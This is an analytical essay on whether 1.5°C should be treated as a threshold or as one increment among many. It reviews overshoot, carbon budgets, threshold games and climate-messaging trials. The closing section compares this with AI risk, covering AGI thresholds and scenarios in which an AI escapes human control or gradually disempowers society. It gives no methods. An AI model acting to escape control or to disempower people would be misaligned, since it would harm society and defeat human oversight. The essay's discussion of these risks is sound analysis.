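Warming above an agreed limit can be treated as a debt. On the IPCC's estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, cooling from 1.8°C to 1.5°C would require removing about 670 billion tonnes, assuming each tonne removed lowers temperatures as much as each tonne emitted raised them. That is nearly 17 years of current CO2 emissions. Somebody has to pay for the removal, and without an agreed limit there would be no agreed point from which to count what anyone owes. In a 2026 commentary that IIASA summarises, Rogelj and others want researchers to look back at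 the decisions that led to the overshoot and work out how carbon removal, support for adaptation and compensation should fit together.

Climate Analytics, a research institute that has long defended the 1.5°C limit, thought UNEP's September report neglected this kind of responsibility. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), the institute's chief executive, Bill Hare, said that UNEP had described the problem well but had done a poor job of showing how to get out of it. The institute found only one passing reference to phasing out fossil fuels in the 141-page report, and no mention of the process that more than 50 countries began at COP30 to pursue a transition away from them. It also complained that UNEP had not reminded governments of their existing commitments, and had sidelined studies in which the most ambitious emissions cuts would halt warming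 by mid-century and bring it well below 1.5°C by 2100.

Hare complained that UNEP announced a failure while saying too little about who should put it right and how. He did not object to the admission that the world would pass 1.5°C, which his own institute called inevitable. The charge is a little unfair, since UNEP did write that countries with more historical responsibility and more capability "should act the hardest and fastest". Still, if the report had measured each country's shortfall against the 1.5°C line, governments would have found it harder to treat the failure as bad luck.

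### Deadlines that move

Asayama and colleagues predicted in 2019 that governments short of time to meet a deadline might borrow more time by extending it. They drew on research into the psychology of scarcity, which finds that people who are short of something focus on it, neglect whatever seems less urgent, and borrow without thinking enough about the consequences.

One way to do this is to redefine the carbon budget. The budget for 1.5°C can count emissions until the temperature first passes that level, or until it returns there after an overshoot. UNEP estimates that, by the first definition, 130 billion tonnes of CO2 remained at the start of 2026, which would last little more than three years at current emissions. A peak of 1.8°C would allow about 670 billion tonnes more, for a total of 800 billion, or 20 years. Using those extra 17 years would leave others to remove the additional CO2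 later.

The UN has now moved the deadline in much this way, by asking governments to return to 1.5°C by the end of the century. Asayama and colleagues expected overshoot to help policymakers "avoid the appearance of policy failure", but UN officials have openly acknowledged the failure. RNZ's *Beyond 1.5* (2025) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the opening of COP30 in November 2025 that "we have failed", and called it a "moral failure". UNEP wrote that overshoot was "by no means an acceptable or preferred pathway".

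UNEP found that reversing a decade of warming at the current rate could take 50 years, even on optimistic assumptions. Debra Roberts, one of the report's lead authors, told reporters that 1.8°C was "the kind of maximum", because further warming would damage the forests and energy systems needed to bring temperatures back down. That is a practical reason for a limit of 1.8°C, though governments could try to raise that limit too.

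### What a temperature target leaves out

Asayama and colleagues also worry that countdown clocks reduce success to a single number, so that governments reward policies that "hit the numbers" and overlook whether they are just or sustainable. A scheme that drove farmers off their land to plant trees would count in full towards a temperature target. Focusing on one number could also affect adaptation. An engineer who designed a sea wall for 1.5°C of warming would build it too low, because current policies lead to 2.6°C.

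Defenders of the 1.5°C limit can answer that island states wanted it for the sake of justice. The Paris Agreement also has goals for adaptation and finance, and the International Court of Justice stressed that governments must carry out the agreement in a way that reflects equity and their different responsibilities and capabilities. So the law doesn't make temperature the only measure. Public debate is different, because few people who have heard of 1.5°C could name the other goals.

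Another objection is that when a parliament declares a climate emergency without saying what should follow, others can use the declaration to justify measures its supporters never wanted. Asayama and colleagues give the examples of authoritarian government and solar geoengineering. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, perhaps with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. It could hold warming at 1.5°C while CO2 continued to accumulate, so governments would appear to have met the deadline. But they would have to keep reflecting sunlight until somebody removed the CO2.

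But increment framing doesn't remove this problem, which comes from measuring success in degrees, with or without a line. If every tenth of a degree matters, then a tenth avoided by reflecting sunlight matters too, at any temperature. Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who co-wrote the 2019 critique of deadlines, pointed out to Grist that nobody can directly control global temperature, except perhaps through solar geoengineering. The Paris goal of net-zero emissions is a partial safeguard, since reflecting sunlight does nothing to meet it.

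### Mistaking a benchmark for a cliff

A policy benchmark works only as long as people remember that it is one. Kopp and colleagues cite interviews and surveys from 2017 in which participants in international climate negotiations often confused negotiated temperature targets with tipping points. The public is unlikely to distinguish them more reliably.

Official language has made the confusion worse. The International Court of Justice called 1.5°C a "threshold" when it declared that figure the primary goal. Borenstein reported that Guterres responded to the September 2026 report by saying humanity was "speeding past the limit to avoid climate catastrophe". Anyone who takes that literally will conclude that catastrophe is now unavoidable. Kopp and colleagues fear that this leads to doomism, the belief that further effort is pointless, and so delays emissions cuts and adaptation. In a lecture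 at Gresham College, the climate physicist Myles Allen gave the example of "deep adaptation", the idea that it is too late to stop climate change and that humanity should put all its resources into surviving it.

People can also conclude the opposite, that anything below the line is safe. OpenGlobalRights' *Overturning 1.5°C* objects to the target on this ground. It points out that floods and heatwaves were already killing people at 1.1°C to 1.3°C of warming, and calls on climate advocates to stop using 1.5°C as a legal standard.

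One reply is that scientists should keep the target and explain it better, but they hardly tried to when it might have helped most. Asayama and colleagues complained in 2019 that the IPCC and most climate scientists had stayed silent while the 12-year deadline spread, and that their silence looked like an endorsement. They urged the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly, even though activists might then accuse the panel of taking sides.

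Throp and Laybourn would instead aim at specific threats, such as tipping points or simultaneous harvest failures in major crop-growing regions. They also think that "every degree counts" is imprecise, because the degrees that trigger tipping points matter more than others. This point is weaker than it could be because scientists have only wide estimates of which degrees those are. Before a government could act on a target of avoiding tipping points, someone would still have to use judgement to convert it into a temperature or a quantity of emissions.

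### Was the goal ever within reach?

Hulme also thinks the goal was a mistake from the start. In early 2025 he told Grist that 1.5°C had been "99 percent impossible" when governments adopted it, and that everyone who understood both the climate and the world's energy system had known this. He accepts that the target may have mobilised people at first, but he expected some of them to feel it was "game over" once the world passed it, and to become cynical or lose focus. He sees climate change as an incremental risk, unlike an asteroid strike, and thinks people have to weigh it against other dangers such as pandemics and war.

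Others disagree about what was possible. The New Zealand climate scientist Andy Reisinger told RNZ that in the late 2010s the world could still have stayed below 1.5°C if emissions had fallen rapidly from 2020. Throp and Laybourn called it "still physically possible" as late as September 2023, because temperatures begin to stabilise once emissions stop. Even UNEP's report contains a path that stays within the remaining budget, in which CO2 emissions fall steadily from 2025 to zero by 2031. A straight-line fall from 40 billion tonnes a year to zero over six years adds up to 120 billion tonnes, just inside the budget of 130 billion. This is physically possible, but no government is planning for it. Hulme's judgement was about energy systems and politics as well as physics, and on that he has turned out to be right.

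A goal can be useful even if nobody reaches it. Greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief. This slowdown makes it harder to argue that an unattainable target discouraged governments from acting, though it doesn't show that the Paris targets caused it, since the price of clean energy was also falling.

Hulme would prefer to encourage countries to move away from fossil fuels without artificial deadlines, or to focus on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which cover poverty, sanitation, education and other matters. The goals have a target date of 2030, but Hulme observes that nobody claims we have only five years left to achieve them, and that the work will continue if the world misses the date. This example supports having a benchmark as much as it supports Hulme. The development goals set targets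 and a date, and people can miss them without concluding that it is too late to improve sanitation. The 1.5°C target could work in the same way if people stopped presenting it as a threshold for catastrophe.

### Did passing 1.5°C look like a false alarm?

Environmentalists have missed many deadlines before. Jesse Reynolds, in Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines*, checked one of them when it fell due. In 2017 Christiana Figueres, who had overseen the Paris talks for the UN, and six other prominent figures wrote in *Nature* that the world had three years to safeguard the climate. If emissions did not start to fall by 2020, they warned, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". They set out milestones for 2020, and Reynolds found that the world was on track for none of them:

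| Milestone for 2020 | Latest figure Reynolds found |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply at least 30% of electricity | 26.4% (2019) |
| Electric vehicles make up at least 15% of new car sales | 2.6% (2019) |
| At least $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion (2018) |

Reynolds argued that missed deadlines make supporters despondent and give opponents an argument, especially if campaigners then announce a new date. He recalled Al Gore's 2006 warning that the world would reach "a point of no return" within ten years without drastic measures.

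The two warnings have aged differently, however. Figueres and her colleagues said when a target would become unreachable, and for 1.5°C they were about right. Gore gave a date for the point of no return itself. Such a warning sounds false once the date passes and daily life continues, even if it was correct.

Asayama et al. and Kopp et al. both predict that 1.5°C will have the same effect. If people expect a catastrophe at that temperature and see none, they may trust climate scientists less. Kopp et al. support this prediction with research on false alarms in weather forecasting, and offer it as a hypothesis for others to test.

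There have been two early tests of whether they are right. The first was 2024, the first calendar year above 1.5°C. Climate activists sprayed "1.5 is dead" over Charles Darwin's grave in Westminster Abbey. They were accusing governments of failing to act and did not claim that scientists had exaggerated.

The second was UNEP's announcement in September 2026. Surangel Whipps Jr., the president of Palau, said it was hard to overstate the emotion of those who had "fought so hard" for the limit. In *Why the UNEP 1.5°C overshoot report must be an urgent call*, written for Greenpeace, Inventor and Jose demanded a rapid transition away from fossil fuels. The World Resources Institute's *Statement* (2026) had "Return is Possible" in its headline. Weaver called the report one of the bleakest UN climate reports he had read, but found no resignation in it. Rob Jackson, a Stanford climate scientist,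 was more pessimistic. He told Borenstein that our best hope was to stop emissions quickly and then reverse them, but that this was "absolutely not" likely.

None of these people treated 1.5°C as a false alarm, but they were scientists, officials and campaigners, who could be expected to trust climate science anyway. The people most likely to feel deceived are those who vaguely remember a 12-year deadline and will see in 2030 that the world hasn't ended. It is also too early for a proper test, because long-term average warming is still about 1.4°C.

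The prediction also depends on nothing terrible happening around 1.5°C, and the recent bleaching of coral reefs already contradicts that. People who live through worse floods and heatwaves may decide that the warnings were correct. The best test would be to survey the same people before and after long-term average warming passes 1.5°C, and see whether trust falls further among those who had expected danger to jump suddenly at that point.

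### A benchmark without a cliff

People on both sides of this argument hold much the same position. Kopp and colleagues, who worry about false precision, still call the Paris targets "valuable milestones" as long as everyone recognises them as policy benchmarks. Rogelj, who wrote that "1.5°C will never die", also wrote that every fraction of a degree counts. The International Court of Justice made 1.5°C the primary goal and, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports, recalled in the same opinion that every increment of warming matters and that even 1.5°C is not safe for most countries and communities. Reisinger told RNZ that countries should keep cutting emissions both because the target is part of their legal obligations and because 1.6°C is better than 1.7°C.

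These ideas are compatible because the benchmark is for judging what governments have done, while the increments are for working out what further effort is worth. Suppose governments lower the peak from 1.8°C to 1.7°C. Someone who cares only about the line would say they have achieved nothing, since both figures are above it, while someone who counts only increments would call it a success and might stop there. On the combined view, governments have prevented a tenth of a degree's worth of harm and cut the excess over 1.5°C by a third, but they are still answerable for the remaining 0.2°C. Speed limits work similarly, since a driver far over the limit gets a heavier penalty than one slightly over, and neither can argue that the limit no longer applies.

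The combined position depends on a believable return to 1.5°C. Völkerrechtsblog's *Still Want to Retain the 1.5-Degree Target?* (2026) explains that the IPCC's sixth assessment described a "high overshoot" as one that exceeds 1.5°C by 0.1°C to 0.3°C for a few decades before temperatures fall back by 2100. A peak of 1.8°C only just fits that description. If warming instead reaches 2.6°C, governments could keep 1.5°C as their stated goal for generations without anyone expecting them to meet it, and the goal would do little to hold them to account. They would then also need a nearer benchmark, and would have to explain from the start that passing it would not bring sudden catastrophe.

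## What have experiments found about how people respond?

The arguments for and against a line at 1.5°C rest on guesses about people: that a line helps them cooperate, that it frightens them into helplessness, or that they give up after crossing it. Researchers have tested some of these guesses in laboratory games, where groups lose real money unless they jointly pay enough to avoid a threshold. They have also run trials in which people read differently worded messages about climate change, then answer questions or decide how much to donate. In the games, a threshold greatly changes behaviour if everybody knows exactly where it is. In the trials, describing the climate as having thresholds has made little difference, and researchers have hardly tested the message that every fraction of a degree matters.

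### Games with a threshold

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the basic game in 2008. Six students each received €40 and played ten rounds, paying €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account each time. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept the money they had not paid in. If it held less, they risked losing all of that money. Five groups out of ten reached the target when the risk was 90%, one did when it was 50%, and none did when it was 10%.

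When the risk of losing their money was 10%, it made sense for groups to miss the target, because a player who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, while one who paid a fair share of €20 kept only the other €20. When the risk was 90%, players in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €4 each, yet half the groups still fell short.

Milinski's players always knew where the threshold was. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared that situation with two others, using 300 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every member of the group received €0.05 for each chip anyone bought. The cheap chips stood for ordinary emissions cuts, the expensive ones for removing CO2 from the air, and the payments for the gradual benefits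 of less warming. The students' instructions did not mention the climate.

Some groups faced only these gradual benefits. Others also lost €15 per player unless the group bought at least 150 chips. In the remaining groups, a computerised wheel picked a threshold from 100 to 200 chips after everyone had chosen. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

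| | Best total for the group | Average target proposed | Average total bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100 | 116 | 49 |
| Threshold known to be 150 | 150 | 152 | 151 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 | 200 | 166 | 77 |

Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. Of the ten groups that did not know the threshold, nine bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the other had a 7% chance.

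### Why an unknown threshold brings back free-riding

Free-riding means leaving others to pay for something that benefits everyone. Without a threshold, a cheap chip costs its buyer 10 cents and returns only 5 to them, although it brings the group 50 cents in total. Each player therefore does better by not buying any, even though the group does best if everyone buys them. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

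A known threshold removes the incentive to free-ride, as long as everyone trusts the others to do their part. Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players buy 15 each, or 135 in total. The tenth player can reach the threshold by buying 15 chips for €6, and avoid losing €15. Buying one chip fewer would save 95 cents, after subtracting the lost return, but cost the player €15.

That trust is necessary because no player can reach 150 alone, and a player who expects the others to buy nothing should buy nothing too. This is a coordination problem, which talking can help to solve. When players knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 18% when the threshold was uncertain and 33% when there was none.

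If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Including the usual 5 cents, a buyer gets back 20 cents from an expensive chip that costs €1, while the group as a whole gets €2. A gradually rising risk of this kind, like the risk from an unknown climate threshold, encourages free-riding, because a player who withholds an expensive chip saves €1 and loses only 20 cents.

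The incentive depends on how wide the range is. If it spans *R* chips, each further chip is worth 15/*R* euros to every player in reduced risk. An expensive chip pays for itself only if 15/*R* + 0.05 is at least 1, so *R* can be no more than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150:

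| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version had at least a 30% chance of escaping. When the range was 20 chips wide instead of 10, no group succeeded, much as the theory predicted.

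Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. In a 2012 experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, players cooperated just as well when they knew where the threshold was but not how much they would lose by crossing it. Learning where an ice sheet's threshold lies would therefore help cooperation more than learning exactly how bad its collapse would be.

No climate threshold is known nearly as precisely as the game's range of 145–155. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that the West Antarctic ice sheet's threshold lies between 1°C and 3°C of warming. But how wide a range players can tolerate also depends on the stakes. By the same formula, if each player stood to lose €95 instead of €15, expensive chips would be worth buying even with a range 100 wide. In theory, then, players could cooperate to avoid a threshold whose location is very uncertain if the disaster were large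 enough, but nobody knows whether the real climate meets that condition.

### Have the results held up?

The two papers from 2014 report identical results for the known threshold and for the widest range, apparently from the same 200 students, so they do not replicate each other. Hurlstone, White and Newell have since repeated the comparison in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, using Milinski's ten-round game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups again did worse when the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240 than when they knew it was $120. Halfway through, some groups learned that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to $84–$156 did not help, but narrowing it to $108–$132 led players to pay more and made success more likely, though not reliably.

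The same team ran a larger version online. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell placed 750 people in groups of five and gave each person 40 tokens. When players knew that the group had to pay 100 tokens, half its total, all 25 groups did. When the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150, 80% of groups still paid at least 100, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Uncertainty had a larger effect when the threshold was higher. With a known threshold of 150 tokens, 64% of groups reached it, but only 28% paid that much when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200.

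Uncertainty does harm, but it does not always cause the total collapse seen in the 2014 experiments. One likely reason is that players in a ten-round game can see whether the others are paying. In the online experiment, more than a third of groups failed to reach even a known threshold when doing so cost three quarters of their money.

### What the games imply about 1.5°C

The known threshold in the games was physical, in the sense that crossing it automatically cost every player €15. A policy benchmark such as 1.5°C is more like the targets that players proposed. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game without a threshold, players proposed an average of 116 chips and bought 49. Agreeing on a number did little to stop free-riding when missing it had no penalty. The results therefore don't show that governments should rally round 1.5°C just because everyone knows where it is.

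The games offer some support for intermediate targets. Hurlstone and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Milinski's team added a threshold for the middle of the game. This modestly increased groups' chance of reaching the final threshold. But the intermediate threshold is not quite the same as a milestone in a climate plan, because missing it had its own consequences.

Barrett and Dannenberg viewed threshold framing more favourably. Players facing an uncertain threshold bought 77 chips on average, 57% more than players facing no threshold. The researchers inferred that negotiators had been right to emphasise "dangerous" climate change from the start, and that this emphasis had probably increased emissions cuts, even though it would not prevent a catastrophe.

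The problem with this inference is that each player with an uncertain threshold stood to lose €15 that the other players did not, and people would presumably pay more to avoid a larger loss however anyone described it. To test framing, researchers would have to keep the payoffs the same and change only the description. For example, they could tell some players that a threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, and tell others that each chip in that range reduces the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point.

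### What happens after people miss a goal?

The games also end too early to show what people do after crossing a line. In Milinski's version, a group can become certain to fail before the last round. Six players can pay at most €48 in the final two rounds, so a group with less than €72 after eight rounds cannot reach €120. Any further payment is wasted, so giving up is the right decision. By contrast, cutting emissions still prevents harm after the world passes 1.5°C, and the games don't show whether people will notice this difference.

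The Research Institute for Sustainability (2025) shares Hulme's worry that missing the target could demoralise people, and adds that those who feel responsible for the climate may react with guilt and shame. This is plausible, but the institute did not test it in an experiment.

The best-known evidence for such a reaction comes from research on dieting. In 1975 the psychologists Peter Herman and Deborah Mack gave some participants milkshakes before asking them to taste ice cream. After a milkshake, people who did not usually restrict their eating ate less ice cream, but those who did restrict it ate more, apparently because they had already broken their diet for the day. Psychologists named this the "what the hell" effect.

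Winona Cochran and Abraham Tesser argued in 1996 that failure does the most damage when a goal is short-term and concerns something to avoid, such as eating no more than a set number of calories today. It does less damage when the goal is distant or concerns something to achieve. The 1.5°C limit concerns something to avoid, but it is also a goal for the century, so their account gives no clear prediction for it. A yearly emissions limit would fit the pattern better.

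In 2013, Maura Scott and Stephen Nowlis came closer to comparing a threshold with increments. They compared single-number goals, such as losing three pounds, with ranges, such as losing two to four. People were more willing to take up the goal again if it had been a range. This is some support for graded goals, though a range still has a lower end that people can miss.

The original effect is less dependable outside the laboratory. In a 2009 study, Janet Tomiyama and colleagues followed dieters through their daily lives and found that breaking the diet did not lead them to overeat afterwards. Dieting also differs greatly from climate change. A dieter who drinks a milkshake knows who is responsible and can start again the next day, whereas someone who hears that the world has passed 1.5°C contributed almost nothing to the failure and cannot fix it alone.

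The online game of Hurlstone and colleagues provides a little evidence about how people respond to bad news in a shared task. Halfway through, some groups learned that they would need to pay around 150 tokens instead of the 100 or so they had expected. In the second half, they paid more than groups that had faced an uncertain threshold from the start, including those that had always faced the higher one. Only 28–36% of them reached 150 tokens, but groups that had known about the higher range all along did no better. The experiment shows that people can respond well to learning that a dangerous threshold is closer than they thought, though these groups still had a chance of avoiding it.

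### Do threshold messages get more attention?

In the summer of 2020, researchers in Germany showed some people one of two forecasts for a world that did not cut its emissions. In one, the temperature rose at a constant rate. In the other, the climate passed tipping points and the temperature rose faster and faster. Each forecast was a short text with an animated graph. Other participants read only basic facts about climate change, or nothing at all. The researchers analysed the answers of 381 people.

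Participants who saw the accelerating forecast rated abrupt changes in the climate as more likely (5.6 on a seven-point scale) than those who saw the steady forecast (4.8). But they were no more worried about climate change and did not consider it more catastrophic.

Each group had only about 95 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more between two groups. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary.) Most participants were well-educated women who already considered climate change a serious threat, so they had little room to become more worried.

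Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024), in *Missing the (tipping) point*, used a larger and more varied sample of 851 Norwegian adults. Half read about tipping points, including abrupt and irreversible change, and the others read a text of similar length about climate change in general. Everyone rated their concern before and after reading on a scale from 1 to 5, where lower numbers meant more concern. The average moved from 2.46 to 2.37 among those who read about tipping points and stayed at 2.54 among the others.

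The final gap in concern between the groups was 0.14 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen reader of the tipping-point text would be more concerned than a randomly chosen reader of the other text only about 54% of the time. These figures overstate the text's effect, because nearly half of the gap existed before anyone had read anything.

Unfamiliarity with tipping points may explain some of this. Only 13% of the Norwegians could give a correct example or feature of one beforehand, and Nadeau and colleagues suspect that a two- or three-minute text was too short to teach a difficult idea. People who had heard about tipping points for years might react more strongly, or they might have stopped paying attention.

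Deadlines seem to have a clearer effect on how threatening people find climate change. In a study of more than 1,000 people by Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse, some participants read a news article with a deadline for meaningful climate action, like the "12 years" of 2018, others read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and a control group read nothing. Readers of the deadline article considered climate change more severe than the control group did, according to the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*.

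King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) reports research in which people found an environmental threat more urgent when they read how much time was left than when they read a date, such as "water shortages by 2046". This may help explain why "12 years" spread so widely. A message that every fraction of a degree matters contains no deadline, so it cannot be made to feel more urgent in this way.

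### Do they make people feel powerless?

Critics of threshold framing worry most about its effect on perceived efficacy, people's belief that what they do, alone or together, can make a difference. Some survey evidence supports them. Rob Bellamy and Mike Hulme surveyed 287 people at the University of East Anglia for a 2011 study and found strong fatalism in how they talked about tipping points, including themes of helplessness and social collapse. But the study did not show whether the idea of tipping points had caused the fatalism or the same people would have been as gloomy about climate change in general.

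In *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, Bellamy (2023) asked a representative sample of 1,773 Britons how effective they expected humanity's response to climate change and to tipping points to be. He found that 28.8% expected the response to climate change to be at least fairly effective, compared with 20.0% for tipping points. Much of the difference was uncertainty. The share who didn't know was 5 percentage points higher for tipping points (15.7%, compared with 10.7%), while the share who expected an ineffective response was 3 points higher (49.2%, compared with 46.1%).

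The experiments have not found that threshold messages make people feel powerless. In the German trial, people who saw the accelerating forecast had as much faith in their own and collective action as those who saw the steady one. In Kohl and Stenhouse's trial, the deadline article and the article refuting it both increased faith in both kinds of action compared with reading nothing. The refutation perhaps had this effect because it told readers that action at any time makes a difference.

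That second result comes closest to testing increment framing. It suggests that the message can encourage people, but not that it encourages them more than a deadline does. Readers of both articles also still had time to act. When the University of Central Florida described the trial in 2021, the supposed deadline of 2030 was nine years away. People may respond differently to a deadline that has just passed.

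Two more studies may add evidence, but their descriptions give only aims, not results. Cole and Constantino (2023), in *The Effects of Communication about Climate Tipping Points on Collective Climate Action*, registered a plan to show people a mock news article about tipping points and measure their sense of efficacy, emotions and behaviour. *Climate Tipping Points and Climate Anxiety*, a paper on the programme of an August 2026 conference, examines whether such news makes people hopeless or cynical.

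### Do they change what people do?

Few trials measure behaviour, and most of those that do rely on small decisions made a few minutes after reading. The German participants could enter a draw for a €50 voucher and choose how much of it to donate to an environmental organisation if they won. Those who had seen either the steady or the accelerating forecast offered about €7 more than those who had read nothing, and the two forecasts had almost the same effect. Telling people something specific about future warming seems to have mattered more than whether the forecast contained a threshold.

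Bellamy's survey suggests that doubts about success do not necessarily weaken support for trying. Only a fifth of his respondents expected an effective response to tipping points, but 83% supported energy efficiency as a response and 79% supported low-carbon energy. However, respondents gave up nothing by expressing support, and the survey had no comparison group.

The best result for threshold framing comes from Kohl and Stenhouse's trial, in which only the deadline article increased support for political action compared with reading nothing. This does not show that the deadline article worked better than its refutation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deadline article raised support by 0.3 points and the refutation by 0.2, and that a rise had to exceed 0.25 to be statistically significant. Only the deadline article's effect would be significant, although the two articles had nearly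 the same effect. Researchers need to compare the two articles with each other, and the university's account of the trial includes no such comparison.

The refutation is also an imperfect stand-in for increment framing, because its readers first heard about the deadline and then learned that it was wrong. A speaker can say that every tenth of a degree matters without mentioning a deadline.

Other kinds of message may influence action more than the choice between describing a threshold and describing increments. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) describes a trial of 17 messages that researchers selected from about 60 proposals. The most consistently effective one told people that collective action had worked before and could work again, and that taking part could make them feel good. This message can accompany either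 framing. A campaigner could say that earlier movements succeeded, then add either that we can still stay below the threshold or that we can still prevent the next tenth of a degree.

Advice to scientists goes further than this evidence supports. In *Communicating on 1.5°C*, a Grantham Institute toolkit, Bird, Brandmayr and colleagues advise climate scientists to avoid words that suggest a cliff edge, including "threshold", "target" and "limit", and to describe impacts that worsen as warming increases. They developed the advice through workshops and tested possible narratives in four focus groups, which can show what people find confusing or off-putting but not what changes their behaviour. The toolkit's own model narrative shows how hard this advice is to follow, because it describes warming above 1.5°C as making climate impacts "notably more dangerous, unpredictable and potentially irreversible".

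No known trial directly compares "every fraction of a degree matters" with a threshold message. Researchers would need about 800 people for each message to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, the size of the gap in Norway. That is feasible, since *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, 2025) tested 17 strategies on 7,624 people. Researchers would also have to tell some participants that the world is about to pass 1.5°C and follow them long enough to see who stops trying.

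## How far does the comparison between climate and AI hold?

*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate professional, offers people working on AI safety five lessons from the climate movement. The first is headed "We built a cliff that wasn't there". The writer grants that the temperature targets were useful, but thinks that presenting 1.5°C as a cliff edge left the movement hastily changing its message once 2024 exceeded it.

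The writer sees something similar in arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Much of the discussion concerns when AGI will arrive, how to define it and which tests would detect it. The writer's hunch is that nobody will be able to identify the moment when the technology flips from safe to dangerous. It might be more useful to look for preparations that make sense whichever forecast is right. (The other four lessons concern adaptation, China, persuasion and what a crisis can achieve.)

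The climate half of this lesson is consistent with the science. The AI half is a hunch, as the writer admits, and it concerns the threshold for AGI, whereas "success or doom" describes what happens after AGI arrives. AGI is a level of capability, so reaching it corresponds to warming passing 1.5°C. Danger can build too gradually for anyone to say when it began and still end in one of two outcomes, as when a slowly leaking ship either sinks or stays afloat.

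### What others have taken from the comparison

People have used climate change to support opposite conclusions about AI. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the former software engineer Barak Gila argues that AI risk resembles climate change because it is "real, but not existential", even though he expects AI agents to be heavily used and not aligned. Isabel Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, is struck that both debates centre on a point of no return and that both have "doomers" who expect an apocalypse. Climate change involves gradual harm as well as possible points of no return, so the comparison alone can't show which AI resembles.

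*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023) makes the fullest comparison. It describes temperature targets as "rallying cries" and argues that most AI risks, like climate risks, have no natural threshold. Each increase in capability may bring somewhat more spam, job loss and automated crime. The essay makes one exception, for the point at which an AI could escape human control. Nobody knows where that point is, so a limit such as "no models above 1 trillion parameters" (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model) would be as arbitrary as 2°C, though it could still be useful, as a speed limit is.

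*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses climate change to explain how an AI catastrophe might build up. On the usual view, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive, an extremely capable AI causes one abrupt disaster. On the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed brings it down. Kasirzadeh likens these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly.

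Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative view with an imagined 2040. Convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) builds on this view and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 description of a "whimper", in which humanity's potential or core values slowly erode. In these accounts the cause is gradual rather than sudden, but there are still two outcomes, because the process ends in a loss that nobody can undo.

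### Is there a threshold at AGI?

In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no level of AI capability will have sudden effects. Societies took decades to make full use of electricity and computers, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect the same of AI. They also deny that there is a critical point past which people lose control of it. They distinguish a system's capability, which is a property of the system, from its power, which depends on what people let it do. For example, however capable an AI was, it could not fully replace medical researchers unless society allowed it to run large experiments on people.

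If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, no single level of capability describes the danger from AI, because the danger also depends on how much power people give it. The Amazon rainforest is a good climate parallel, because its threshold depends on deforestation as well as temperature. The Amazon can still tip, so a danger that depends on two factors can still have a threshold.

The best-known opposing forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, the AI Futures Project team behind the scenario rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control it without aligning it.

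The acceleration they expect comes from a feedback like the one that can give an ice sheet a threshold. Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. As with melting ice, the outcome depends on whether each round of improvement causes another at least as large. Kapoor and Narayanan expect costs and the need for real-world data to keep the feedback weak, but they acknowledge that they could be wrong and that some effects might then be sudden.

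The two sides describe what they agree on in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025. *Notes from the other existential risk* welcomes this as a better use of time than arguing over the distance to a cliff. *Common Ground* sets out several preparations that make sense under either forecast, such as independent audits, whistleblower protection and keeping current AI systems out of autonomous control of critical systems.

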